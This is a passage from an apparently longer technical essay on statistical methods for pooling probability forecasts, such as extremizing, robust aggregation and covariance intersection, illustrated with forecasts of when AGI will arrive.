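In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting proved more generally that averaging the forecasts of calibrated people gives an uncalibrated, underconfident forecast, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) explain in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

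Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each watch a separate flip of it and then estimate the chance that it has two heads. If both see heads, both answer 2/3, so their average is also 2/3, but the two flips together justify 4/5. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the average is 1/3, but the coin must be fair, so the right answer is 0. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet in both cases their average is too close to the prior of 1/2.

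The general result for the linear pool takes only a few lines. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\bar p$ be the linear pool. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between $y$ and $p_i$ equals the variance of $p_i$. Adding these up with the pool's weights gives

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y,\bar p) = \sum_i w_i\operatorname{Var}(p_i) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar p) + \sum_{i<j} w_iw_j\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-p_j)^2\right]$$

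If the pool were calibrated, the covariance on the left would equal $\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)$. The last sum is positive whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree, so the outcome moves by more than one point, on average, for each point that the pool moves. The correction should push the pool away from its long-run average, which for calibrated forecasters is the base rate of the event and need not be 50%.

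The proof assumes that forecasters disagree because they have different information. They might instead have the same information and make different mistakes with it. In that case they aren't individually calibrated, and averaging their forecasts is right. Satopää and colleagues consider this explanation implausible for most forecasting, because it requires everyone to apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small errors. It may be partly true of AGI forecasters who all extrapolate METR's measurements.

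In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues applied many pooling methods to geopolitical forecasts. They found that simple averaging helped almost entirely by cancelling noise, while prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and drew more information out of the group.

### How the right amount depends on overlap

The partial-information model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar specifies exactly how far a pooler should extremize. It treats all the information that bears on an event as a line of length 1, made up of many tiny pieces. Each piece counts slightly for or against the event, and the event happens if the total is positive. The sum over any part $B$ of the line, $X_B$, is normally distributed with mean zero and variance equal to the length of $B$. The covariance between two such sums is the length of the overlap between the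 two parts, so it measures how much information they share.

Forecaster $i$ sees the sum over a part of length $\delta_i$. The pieces they haven't seen are as likely to favour the event as to count against it, and their total has a variance of $1-\delta_i$. With $\Phi$ again as the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the forecaster's probability is

$$p_i = \Phi\left(\frac{X_{B_i}}{\sqrt{1-\delta_i}}\right)$$

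Someone who has seen nothing answers 50%, and someone who has seen almost everything is nearly certain. Everyone in between is calibrated but cautious.

The best possible pool would belong to someone who had seen every piece that any forecaster saw, counting each piece once. If those pieces cover a length $\delta'$ and sum to $X_{B'}$, this person's forecast is $\Phi(X_{B'}/\sqrt{1-\delta'})$. A real pooler sees only the probabilities and has to work backwards from them. In the simplest case, each of $N$ forecasters has seen the same amount $\delta$, and any two of them share a proportion $\lambda$ of what they have seen. The best forecast that the pooler can make is then

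$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\lambda}\sum_i X_{B_i}}{\sqrt{1-\frac{N\delta}{1+(N-1)\lambda}}}\right)$$

The numerator is the pooler's estimate of the total, and the denominator reflects how much remains unknown. Dividing by the average of the forecasters' own values of $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$, a scale that behaves much like log-odds, shows how far the pooler should extremize:

$$\alpha = \gamma\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda}$$

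Suppose five forecasters have each seen a tenth of the information and their average on this scale corresponds to 60%.

| Overlap λ | Multiplier α | Best pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 60% |

Five moderately confident forecasts justify near certainty if their evidence doesn't overlap, but no more confidence than each forecaster already has if it overlaps completely. The multiplier is also larger when each forecaster knows more. At an overlap of 0.5, it would be 2.0 if each had seen 30% of the information.

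Satopää and colleagues also proved that when forecasters have different information, the multiplier an all-knowing pooler would choose is more likely than not to exceed 1. On a particular question, the multiplier can take any value, even a negative one, because the evidence that each forecaster missed may point the other way. Extremizing therefore helps over many questions but may not help on a single one, such as "AGI by 2030".

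The pooler can estimate $\delta$ and $\lambda$ from a single set of forecasts, because better-informed people tend to give answers further from 50% and people with overlapping information tend to give similar answers. This is useful for AGI, where nobody has a record of past errors. However, the version of the model that Satopää and colleagues worked out assumes a prior of 50%. A pooler using it would infer from five forecasts of 3% for AGI next year that the forecasters knew a great deal, when they might know little and simply have started from a low prior.

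### What happened in the geopolitical tournaments

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Starting in 2011, IARPA posed 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to answer them.

Baron and colleagues used the first year's data, in which 1,973 forecasters attempted an average of 47 questions each. A typical question stayed open for about eight weeks. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The forecasters rated their own expertise on every question. The researchers split them into a more expert and a less expert half, then searched for the value of $a$ that gave the best Brier score over the 80 questions with two possible answers.

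| Group and pool | Best $a$ | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These are large corrections. A factor of 2.43 turns a pooled forecast of 70% into 89%, and a factor of 3.08 turns it into 93%. The pattern also fits the theory. The less expert half needed more extremizing, presumably because they felt they were missing more information, and the mean needed more than the median because its correction must also undo the compression at the ends of the scale. After the correction, the less expert group had the better score.

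But the researchers chose each factor using the same questions they scored it on. A factor chosen this way can't do worse than no factor, so some of the improvement would probably disappear on new questions. Baron and colleagues presented the numbers as an illustration of their model. In later work, they found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasters had already been too extreme.

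Extremizing an average of log-odds also did well in a larger comparison. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that a version with one adjustable number beat several widely used pooling methods on 69 geopolitical events, with forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

The test of the partial-information model was harder because the model had to work without using past outcomes. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used only second-year tournament forecasts from the 44 "superforecasters" chosen for their accuracy in the first year. They had forecast 123 events, of which 23 happened, with an average of 24 forecasts per event. The model estimated the overlap separately for each event from the forecasts alone. Its Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the average probability and 0.128 for the average of log-odds.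 Giving every event the base rate of 19% would have scored 0.152. The model's score is about 7% better than the plain average's, a much smaller gain than those in the table above, and averaging log-odds achieves nearly half of it.

When superforecasters in the same project worked in teams, their average forecast often needed little or no extremizing. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to team members knowing and sharing so much that each person's forecast already reflected nearly all of the team's information. This finding matters more for AGI than any of the scores above, because the groups that publish AGI forecasts read one another's work. They aren't one team, but they are probably closer to these teams than to a crowd of strangers.

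### Averaging and then moving away from the prior

Bell curves and equal overlaps are convenient assumptions, and real evidence may satisfy neither. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, asked what extremizing can guarantee without them. In their set-up, the pooler chooses a rule, and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows so as to make the rule perform badly. They measure performance by the share of the possible improvement on the prior that the pool achieves:

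$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y^*-X)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y^*-\mu)^2\right]}$$

Here $\mu$ is the prior, $X$ is the pooled forecast, and $Y^*$ is what someone with all the experts' information would forecast. A perfect pool scores 1, and one that does no better than the prior scores 0.

No pooling rule can guarantee more than 0 against an unrestricted adversary. For example, suppose two experts each see one flip of a fair coin, and the question is whether the two flips differ. One flip alone gives no information about the answer, so both experts say 50%. The two flips together determine the answer, but no formula can recover it from two reports of 50%.

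Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require the experts' signals to be substitutes, which means roughly that each extra signal is worth less the more one already knows. Their exact condition, projective substitutes, concerns how well one group of experts can predict another group's opinion. Suppose the members of group $B$ share everything they know and make a forecast, and the members of group $A$, having shared what they know among themselves, guess what that forecast is. Write $G(A,B)$ for the expected squared error of group $A$'s best guess. For all groups $A$ and $B$ and every expert $i$, the condition is

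$$G(A\cup\{i\},\,B\cup\{i\}) \le G(A,B)$$

In other words, if expert $i$ tells both groups what they know, group $A$ gets no worse at predicting group $B$'s forecast. The coin flip example violates this condition. At first, the first expert knows that the second will forecast 50%. If the first expert shares their observation, the second can work out the answer, so the first can no longer predict the second's forecast.

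Under this condition the pooler can average the forecasts and move the average away from the prior by a fixed factor $d$:

$$X = \mu + d\,(\bar y - \mu)$$

where $\bar y$ is the average forecast. The factor that Neyman and Roughgarden derive is about 1.3 for two experts and 1.5 for five, and it approaches $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, as the number of experts grows. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees.

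| Experts | One expert at random | Average | Average, then extremize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

These are worst cases, and ordinary performance should be better. Knowing the prior matters, because with five experts no rule that ignores it can guarantee more than 36%.

The factor is modest because the pooler doesn't know how much evidence the experts share. If five experts all have the same signal, the right factor is 1. If they have five independent signals that add up to the answer, the right factor is 5, because the average is only a fifth as far from the prior as it should be. A pooler who can't tell these cases apart does best with a factor of 5/3, which achieves 56% of the possible improvement in either case. A pooler who knew how much evidence the experts share could do better.

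Pieces of evidence about AGI may not always be substitutes. One research team might learn how much computing power AGI will need, while another learns how fast computing power will grow. Neither fact narrows down the date much without the other, so both teams might stay close to their prior even though the two facts together would settle the question. Extremizing their forecasts can't recover information that neither forecast reveals. The substitutes condition is much easier to satisfy when both teams have read the same chart of recent progress, since the second reading adds nothing to the first.

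### When the pool should move back towards 50%

In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), Lichtendahl and co-authors challenge the habit of extremizing by default. They accept that an average forecast tends to be underconfident, but argue that some pooled forecasts should be made less extreme, which they call anti-extremizing.

Moving a pooled forecast away from 50% can be a mistake when the forecasters start from a low prior. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 10% chance of some event, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their forecast to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 9/4, so the two together raise the odds from 1/9 to 9/16, a probability of 36%. That is nearer to 50% than either forecast. Doubling the log-odds around 50% would instead give 6%, which is below the 10% they both started from.

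Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem applies to calibrated forecasters. If individual forecasters are overconfident, their average may be about right or still too extreme. So the pooler needs to know the forecasters' priors, how well calibrated they are, and how much evidence they share.

### Doubling an AGI forecast

Epoch AI's old judgment-based pool shows how much the starting point can matter, and the arithmetic would be the same for newer forecasts. The pool gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. For an extremizing factor $d$ and a reference point $\pi$, the extremized forecast is

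$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + d\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

With a factor of 2 and a reference point of 50%, the second logarithm is zero, so the formula squares the odds. The odds of 1 to 3 for AGI by 2030 become 1 to 9, or 10%.

The obvious alternative to a 50% prior is Epoch AI's model-based average, which was 8%, 27% and 54% for the same three dates. Epoch AI described the model-based forecasts as roughly like priors and the judgment-based ones as roughly like updated forecasts. For 2030, squaring the odds of 1 to 3 and dividing by the prior odds of 8 to 92 gives 1.28 to 1, or 56%.

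| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-based pool | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Log-odds doubled around 50% | 10% | 64% | 98% |
| Distance from the model-based average doubled | 56% | 83% | 98% |

Both adjustments apply the same factor to the same pool, but their probabilities of AGI by 2030 differ by 46 percentage points. Extremizing around 50% leaves the median date at 2045, because a probability of 50% stays at 50%. It narrows the distribution, so the 10th and 90th percentiles move to where the 25th and 75th used to be. A pooler who does this claims that the forecasters were right about the median date but too unsure of it. Extremizing away from the model-based average instead moves the median from 2045 to before 2030. This implies that the forecasters had good reasons to expect AGI sooner than the models predicted, and that each of them reported only part of those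 reasons.

The second claim applies the theory more sensibly, since nobody's prior for AGI by 2030 was 50% merely because the question has two answers. But it also carries a greater risk of double counting. Epoch AI thought it likely that most of the judgment-based forecasts relied on recent progress in machine learning and on trends in research inputs. If that shared evidence was the main reason the forecasters moved to earlier dates than the models gave, doubling the move counts the evidence twice.

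The size of the factor can be checked against the correlation it implies. When the sources are equally strong and equally correlated, the supra-Bayesian rule is this same formula with

$$d = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For five sources, doubling is right if ρ is 0.375. If ρ is 0.8, the factor should be only 1.19, which gives adjusted forecasts of 30%, 63% and 91%, much closer to the original pool. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI weighted its five sources unequally.

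Applying Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for five experts to the probabilities themselves has a milder effect. It gives 34% by 2030 with the model-based prior and 12% with a prior of 50%. For 2100, however, the model-based prior gives an impossible 106%, which is why people who extremize probabilities usually work in log-odds.

### Whether a factor from geopolitics carries over

Borrowing a factor that worked in the tournaments doesn't avoid these choices, because a factor fitted to past questions reflects how much evidence those forecasters shared, how cautious they were and how often the events happened. Fewer than one in five of the events in the superforecasters' questions happened, so lowering forecasts that were already below 50% would usually have helped. There is no comparable record of how often AGI arrives by a given date.

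AGI forecasts may also involve a different kind of uncertainty. Baron and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty due to information a forecaster hasn't seen and uncertainty nobody can remove because the information doesn't exist yet. Only the first justifies extremizing. Whether a president will resign next month often depends on facts that somebody already knows, and a large crowd may include people who know some of them. The date of AGI depends partly on discoveries not yet made. If that is the main reason AGI forecasters are unsure, the group is right to be unsure, and extremizing would make its forecast overconfident.

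The method also assumes that errors are equally likely on either side of the best available forecast. If something every forecaster has read biases their forecasts too early or too late, the average has the same bias, and extremizing away from the prior increases that bias.

Metaculus has tried extremizing on questions about AI. For some years it produced two aggregates. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction dates from June 2017, according to Wikipedia, and Metaculus staff have confirmed that it weighted people by their past performance and extremized the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, only slightly better than the Community Prediction's 0.108. Metaculus retired it in November 2024 and keeps it only as a historical record, so the platform's current AGI medians are not extremized.

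Before the change, Metaculus staff compared the two aggregates on all the platform's resolved AI questions. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Metaculus Prediction did better, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207. On 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, as AGI timeline questions do, it did slightly worse, 0.103 against 0.096, on a score that averages the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The comparison can't separate the effect of extremizing from that of weighting by past performance. But when a reader asked about the numerical questions, one of the analysts said that on those where the community had done worst, forecasters were already overconfident and extremizing made them more so.

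## The case for rules that hold whatever the dependence

Winkler's formula needs the correlations between forecasters' errors, and the right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Nobody knows either for AGI. In robust aggregation, the pooler picks the rule that does least badly under the worst possible dependence, instead of guessing what the dependence is. Neyman and Roughgarden derived their extremizing factor this way, although they assumed that the pooler knows the prior.

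### Regret against someone who sees everything

Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, treat pooling as a game against an adversary. The experts share a prior, each sees a private signal, and each reports a calibrated probability. The pooler sees only the reports. An imaginary omniscient forecaster sees every signal and knows exactly how the signals are related. If $p^*$ is that forecaster's probability and $f$ is the pooling rule, the rule's regret over a class $\mathcal{C}$ of possible situations is

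$$R(f) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_P\left[\left(f(p_1,\dots,p_m) - p^*\right)^2\right]$$

This is the largest amount by which the pooler's squared error under the rule can exceed the omniscient forecaster's. As with AGI, the pooler combines forecasts only once and has no past forecasts to learn from.

If the signals can be related in any way, no rule guarantees a regret below 1/4. A pooler can achieve 1/4 by ignoring the experts and always answering 50%. The difficult case is again predicting whether two coin flips differ. There the pooler is judged against someone who saw both flips, but Arieli and colleagues show that the limit stays at 1/4 even if the rival sees only the reports and knows how the signals are related. Suppose that every forecast is slightly above or slightly below 50%. In one world, matching forecasts mean that the event will happen and differing forecasts mean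 that it won't, while in another world the meanings are reversed. A rival who knows which world they are in can tell from the reports whether the event will happen, but a pooler who doesn't know has no reason to move far from 50%.

Someone who followed this advice when pooling AGI forecasts would give a 50% chance each to arrival by next year, by 2050 and by 2100, which is absurd. Worst-case reasoning is useful only after the pooler rules out some kinds of dependence.

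Even ordinary overlap in evidence can hide information from a pooler. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) gives an example with a 50% prior and three signals, each right three times in four. One expert sees the first and second signals, and the other sees the second and third. If the shared signal is yes and both private signals are no, each expert sees one yes and one no and reports 50%, but the three signals together justify 25%. If all three signals are reversed, both experts still report 50%, but the right answer is 75%. The pooler can't distinguish these cases from the reports, even knowing how accurate the signals are and which expert sees which. In other arrangements, a pooler can learn the best rule by observing enough outcomes, but there will be only one outcome for AGI.

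### One formula for two kinds of overlap

Arieli and colleagues get much better guarantees for two experts by restricting the dependence. In one case, one expert has seen everything the other has and more, but the pooler doesn't know which expert is which. The plain average then has a regret of 0.0625. Its worst case is a prior of 50% where one expert knows only the prior and the other knows the answer, so the average is always 25 percentage points from the truth. Following the more extreme forecast is worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714, because the less informed expert may be the more extreme one.

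The best rule is a weighted average with weights proportional to $1/(p_i(1-p_i))$, so forecasts near 0 or 1 count for more. If the forecasts are more than 40 points apart, the rule uses the square roots of those weights. Its regret is $(5\sqrt5-11)/8$, or about 0.0225, and no rule can guarantee less. That corresponds to a typical miss of 15 points, compared with 25 for the simple average.

In the other case, the experts' signals are independent given the outcome. The independence pool would be exactly right if the pooler knew the prior. Arieli and colleagues instead apply it with the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior. Their rule has a regret of 0.0260, and no rule can get below 0.0225 here either.

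The two rules come from opposite assumptions about overlap, but a little algebra shows that they are identical for forecasts within 40 points of each other:

$$p = \frac{p_1p_2(2-p_1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The formula combines forecasts of 10% and 30% for AGI by some date into 16%, slightly further from 50% than their average of 20%. It combines two forecasts of 20% into 20%, so agreement never counts as extra evidence. Someone pooling two forecasts can therefore use it without deciding whether the teams' evidence is separate or one team's includes the other's. The guarantees assume that both teams are calibrated and started from the same prior, which are demanding assumptions for AGI forecasters.

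Recent work has nearly closed the gap between 0.0225 and 0.0260. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) give a simple log-odds formula with a regret just under 0.0226 for independent signals. They also study a case closer to AGI forecasting, where the experts' evidence is about a hidden condition that only makes the outcome more or less likely. For example, experts may learn from a chart of AI progress how fast the field is moving, but that pace doesn't determine whether AGI will arrive by 2035. The older rules they tested have a regret above 0.03 in this setting. A version of their log-odds formula achieves 0.0255, and no rule can do better than 0.0234. When they allow any dependence between the experts, the best possible regret returns to 0.25, even if the pooler knows how often each expert gives each forecast.

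### More forecasters and an unknown prior

A pooler who has no idea of the prior can't make up for it by adding forecasters. Arieli and colleagues give an example that could apply to AGI. Suppose a large number of forecasters have independent evidence about whether AGI will arrive by some date, and three quarters of them say 75% while the rest say 25%. If they all started from 50%, we would expect this split when AGI does arrive by the date. If they all started from 70%, we would expect it when AGI doesn't, because moving from 70% to 75% takes very little evidence and moving from 70% to 25% takes a lot. Someone who knew the prior would therefore be nearly certain that AGI will arrive by the date if the prior was 50%, and nearly certain that it won't if the prior was 70%.

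By chaining many such situations together, Arieli and colleagues prove that with $n$ independent and equally informed experts, every rule has a regret of at least

$$\frac14 - 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}$$

This approaches 1/4 as $n$ grows, so in the limit no rule can guarantee a better result than always answering 50%. But the formula is a strong constraint only for very large crowds. It is negative for ten forecasters, so it rules nothing out, and it is barely above zero for a thousand. In practice, someone pooling AGI forecasts should spend some effort finding out what the forecasters believed before they saw their evidence.

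Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Arieli and others that, for large groups making yes-or-no recommendations, the only optimal rule is to pick one member at random and follow that person's recommendation. A planning office is unlikely to adopt this rule, but it shows how little a crowd can add to a worst-case guarantee when its members may all be repeating one another.

### Putting a limit on the dependence

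A pooler might not know the dependence but still have an opinion on how strong it could be. Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, express that opinion as a single number $a \ge 1$. For every combination of signals $s_1,\dots,s_m$ and either outcome $\omega$, the pooler considers only situations in which

$$\frac1a \le \frac{P(s_1,\dots,s_m \mid \omega)}{P(s_1 \mid \omega)\cdots P(s_m \mid \omega)} \le a$$

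If $a$ is 1, the signals are independent given the outcome. If $a$ is 3, a combination of signals can be up to three times as common, or as little as a third as common, as independence would imply. Levy and Razin prove that the defensible pooled odds are exactly those between $1/a^2$ and $a^2$ times the odds from the independence pool. The factor is squared because dependence can make the observed signals up to $a$ times as common under one outcome and as little as $1/a$ times as common under the other.

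Pooling Epoch AI's five judgment-based forecasts of AGI by 2030 as if they were independent, with a prior of 10%, gave a probability of 89%. The table shows how much that figure could change.

| Limit $a$ | Defensible chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 66% to 97% |
| 3 | 47% to 99% |
| 5.5 | 21% to 99.6% |

The logarithmic pool of the same forecasts was 21%. A pooler who thinks that figure might be right must accept that the evidence could depart from independence by a factor of 5.5, and the range then covers almost every probability. The pooler also still has to choose a number from the range. Levy and Razin assume that a cautious person acts on whichever end is worse for them. Someone preparing for an early arrival would plan for the top of the range, while an investor whose returns depend on AGI arriving soon would plan for the bottom.

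A fixed limit offers much less protection as forecasts accumulate. Suppose every forecaster starts from 10% and reports 20%. With $a = 5.5$ and five forecasters, the lowest defensible answer is about 17%. With ten, it is 92%, although every forecaster still reports 20%. Each new forecast multiplies the odds from the independence pool by 9/4, while the allowance for dependence stays the same. Levy and Razin think this partly explains why sophisticated people can act as though they had ignored correlation altogether, and they apply it to the rating of complex mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A pooler who uses their method on AGI forecasts would have to raise $a$ with every source that might be repeating the others.

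### When the safest course is a single source

Someone who has to act on the forecasts may care more about the consequences than about squared error. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) assumes that this person knows how reliable each source is by itself but not how the sources are related, and looks for the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. If there are two possible outcomes and two possible actions, that strategy is to follow the single best source and ignore the others.

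The example is a treatment that helps Covid patients (a payoff of 30) and harms flu patients (−20). Each patient is equally likely to have either disease. Cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and fever occurs in 50% and 90% respectively. No study has recorded both symptoms together. If the symptoms were independent given the disease, the best policy would be to treat everyone except people with a fever and no cough. The table compares that policy with those that use one symptom.

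| Policy | Average payoff if symptoms are independent | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Treat if there is a cough | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Treat if there is no fever | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Treat unless there is a fever and no cough | 8.75 | 7.5 |

Using both symptoms gains 0.25 if the independence assumption is right and can lose 1 if it is wrong. The loss occurs if all the patients with neither symptom have flu, since this policy treats them. No other way of using the two symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5 either. For instance, if every patient without a cough has a fever, fever never changes the best decision.

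With more than two actions, different sources can guide different parts of the decision. If there is also a treatment for flu, the safest plan bases the Covid treatment on cough and the flu treatment on fever. This guarantees 17, while using either symptom for both treatments guarantees only 15. Similarly, an organisation planning for AGI might use one source to decide on emergency measures for the next two years and another for its plans for the 2040s. With three or more possible outcomes, even a yes-or-no decision can require several sources.

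Learning that forecasters share a source doesn't by itself allow the pooler to be less cautious. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that any pattern of dependence could result from a common origin, because that origin could be everything the sources saw. So if a pooler learns that two AGI teams both used METR's measurements, the worst case doesn't change until the pooler also learns how the teams used them. A pooler who knows exactly how some of the sources are related can merge them into one and compare the merged source with the rest.

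This approach also conflicts with extremizing. When there are two outcomes, one of the safest strategies always stays within the range of the sources' recommendations and follows them when they all agree. An extremized forecast can be more confident than any of the sources. *Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion about investment, that an investor who is unsure enough about how assets move together should hold only one risky asset.

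The theorem assumes that the decision maker can rank the sources, but there is no record of AGI forecasts that came true to show which source is best. De Oliveira and colleagues extend their result to sources of uncertain quality, where the decision maker follows the source with the best guaranteed performance, but for AGI that guarantee could be close to worthless for every source.

### Covariance intersection

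Engineers met double counting in networks of sensors. One sensor passes its estimate to a second, the second combines it with its own and sends back the result, and the first then counts its own reading again. In 1997, Julier and Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection to prevent this. For two estimates with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the combined estimate has

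$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{w}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1-w}{\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{w\mu_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(1-w)\mu_2}{\sigma_2^2}\right), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Precision is one over the variance. The independence pool adds the two precisions, and covariance intersection takes their weighted average. If each estimate has a variance of 1, the pooled variance is therefore 0.5 under the independence pool and 1 under covariance intersection. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this kind of gap as what is lost when the correlation is unknown.

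The rule is safe because its stated variance is never smaller than its true variance, provided that the two original variances are honest. If the errors have correlation ρ, the true variance of the combined estimate is

$$\sigma^4\left(\frac{w^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(1-w)^2}{\sigma_2^2} + \frac{2w(1-w)\rho}{\sigma_1\sigma_2}\right)$$

This is largest when ρ is 1, which makes the bracket the square of $w/\sigma_1 + (1-w)/\sigma_2$. The square of a weighted average can't exceed the weighted average of the squares, which is $1/\sigma^2$. So the true variance is at most $\sigma^4/\sigma^2 = \sigma^2$. According to *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, engineers call an estimator with this property conservative.

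For bell curves, covariance intersection is simply a logarithmic pool, as Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, explain in their survey. The log density of a bell curve is $-(T-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2$ plus a constant. A weighted average of two such expressions is

$$-\frac{T^2}{2}\left(\frac{w}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1-w}{\sigma_2^2}\right) + T\left(\frac{w\mu_1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{(1-w)\mu_2}{\sigma_2^2}\right) + \text{constant}$$

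The first bracket is the precision of the combined estimate, and the second divided by the first is its mean, as in Julier and Uhlmann's rule. The weights must sum to one. If each weight were one instead, the precisions would add up and the result would be the independence pool. A logarithmic pool of bell-shaped AGI forecasts is therefore guaranteed to have a wide enough range however much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, as long as each forecaster's own range was wide enough.

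That condition is doubtful for AGI. Engineers usually choose $w$ to make the combined estimate as precise as possible, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. For a single quantity such as an arrival date, the weighted average of two precisions is highest when all the weight is on the larger one. The rule then keeps the narrower forecast, from whichever source sounded more certain, and discards the other. *Safe Fusion* (Gustafsson and Hendeby) describes this as a very conservative approach. The rule is more useful for a robot's position, where one sensor may be good at measuring north to south and another east to west.

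*Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) warns that if the error of any estimate is understated, the error of the covariance intersection result very likely will be too. The combined variance does not depend on how far apart the estimates are. If two AGI forecasts are centred on 2032 and 2047, the combined forecast is as wide as if both were centred on 2032, although the 15-year gap might be a sign that someone is overconfident. The linear pool widens when the forecasts are further apart, so it gives some protection against understating the error.

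Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest guaranteed error bound for two estimates when their correlation could be anything. For three or more estimates, the bound may be wider than necessary. Engineers have designed less cautious variants, such as inverse covariance intersection, but *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) notes that the papers proposing that method did not report its effect on the actual size of the errors.

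### What caution costs with AGI forecasts

The three AGI forecasts from the earlier example show the drawback. A and B rest on the same report, and each has a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of 6 years. C rests on private evidence and has a mean of 2047 and a standard deviation of 9 years.

| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independence pool | 2034.7 | 3.8 years |
| Covariance intersection, equal weights | 2034.7 | 6.6 years |
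| Covariance intersection, narrowest result | 2032.0 | 6.0 years |
| Best source, if the pooler trusts C most | 2047.0 | 9.0 years |
| A and B as one source, C independent | 2036.6 | 5.0 years |

The last row is correct if the evidence is as described. Covariance intersection with equal weights is the same as the logarithmic pool, so it avoids the false precision of the independence pool but still counts the report twice in the central estimate. The narrowest version counts the report once, but only by discarding C, the one forecast with different evidence.

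Arieli and colleagues' formulas for two experts apply to one date at a time. A gives AGI a 69% chance of arriving by 2035 and C gives it 9%. Their average is 39%, and the rule that uses the average as a guess at the prior gives 26%. The other rule switches at a gap of 40 points between the forecasts, so its pooled probability can fall from one date to a later one. That makes it unsuitable for a whole arrival distribution, because AGI can't be less likely to have arrived by a later date. For example, if the two forecasts rise from 9.9% and 50% at one date to 10.2% and 50.1% at a slightly later one, the gap falls just below 40 points and the pooled probability drops from 25% to 21%.

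The strongest objection to these rules is that the worst case may be far-fetched. Discarding C is the best choice only if the correlation between the errors of A and C is 6/9, or about 0.67, as it would be if C were a copy of A with noise added. A pooler who knows that C is based on separately gathered evidence has good reason to think it isn't a copy, but these rules ignore that knowledge.

A less drastic option is to guard only against correlations that seem plausible. Suppose the pooler treats A and B as one source and thinks its correlation with C is between 0 and 0.3. The safest weights are then Winkler's weights for 0.3, because a weighted average becomes less accurate as the correlation rises. They give a mean of 2035.5 and a standard deviation of 5.6 years. Compared with assuming full independence, this moves the date by about a year and widens the range by about 12%, whereas guarding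 against every possible correlation would move the date by more than four years. The pooler still has to justify 0.3, but an upper limit is easier to justify than an exact correlation.

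## The case for treating agreement on shared evidence as confirmation

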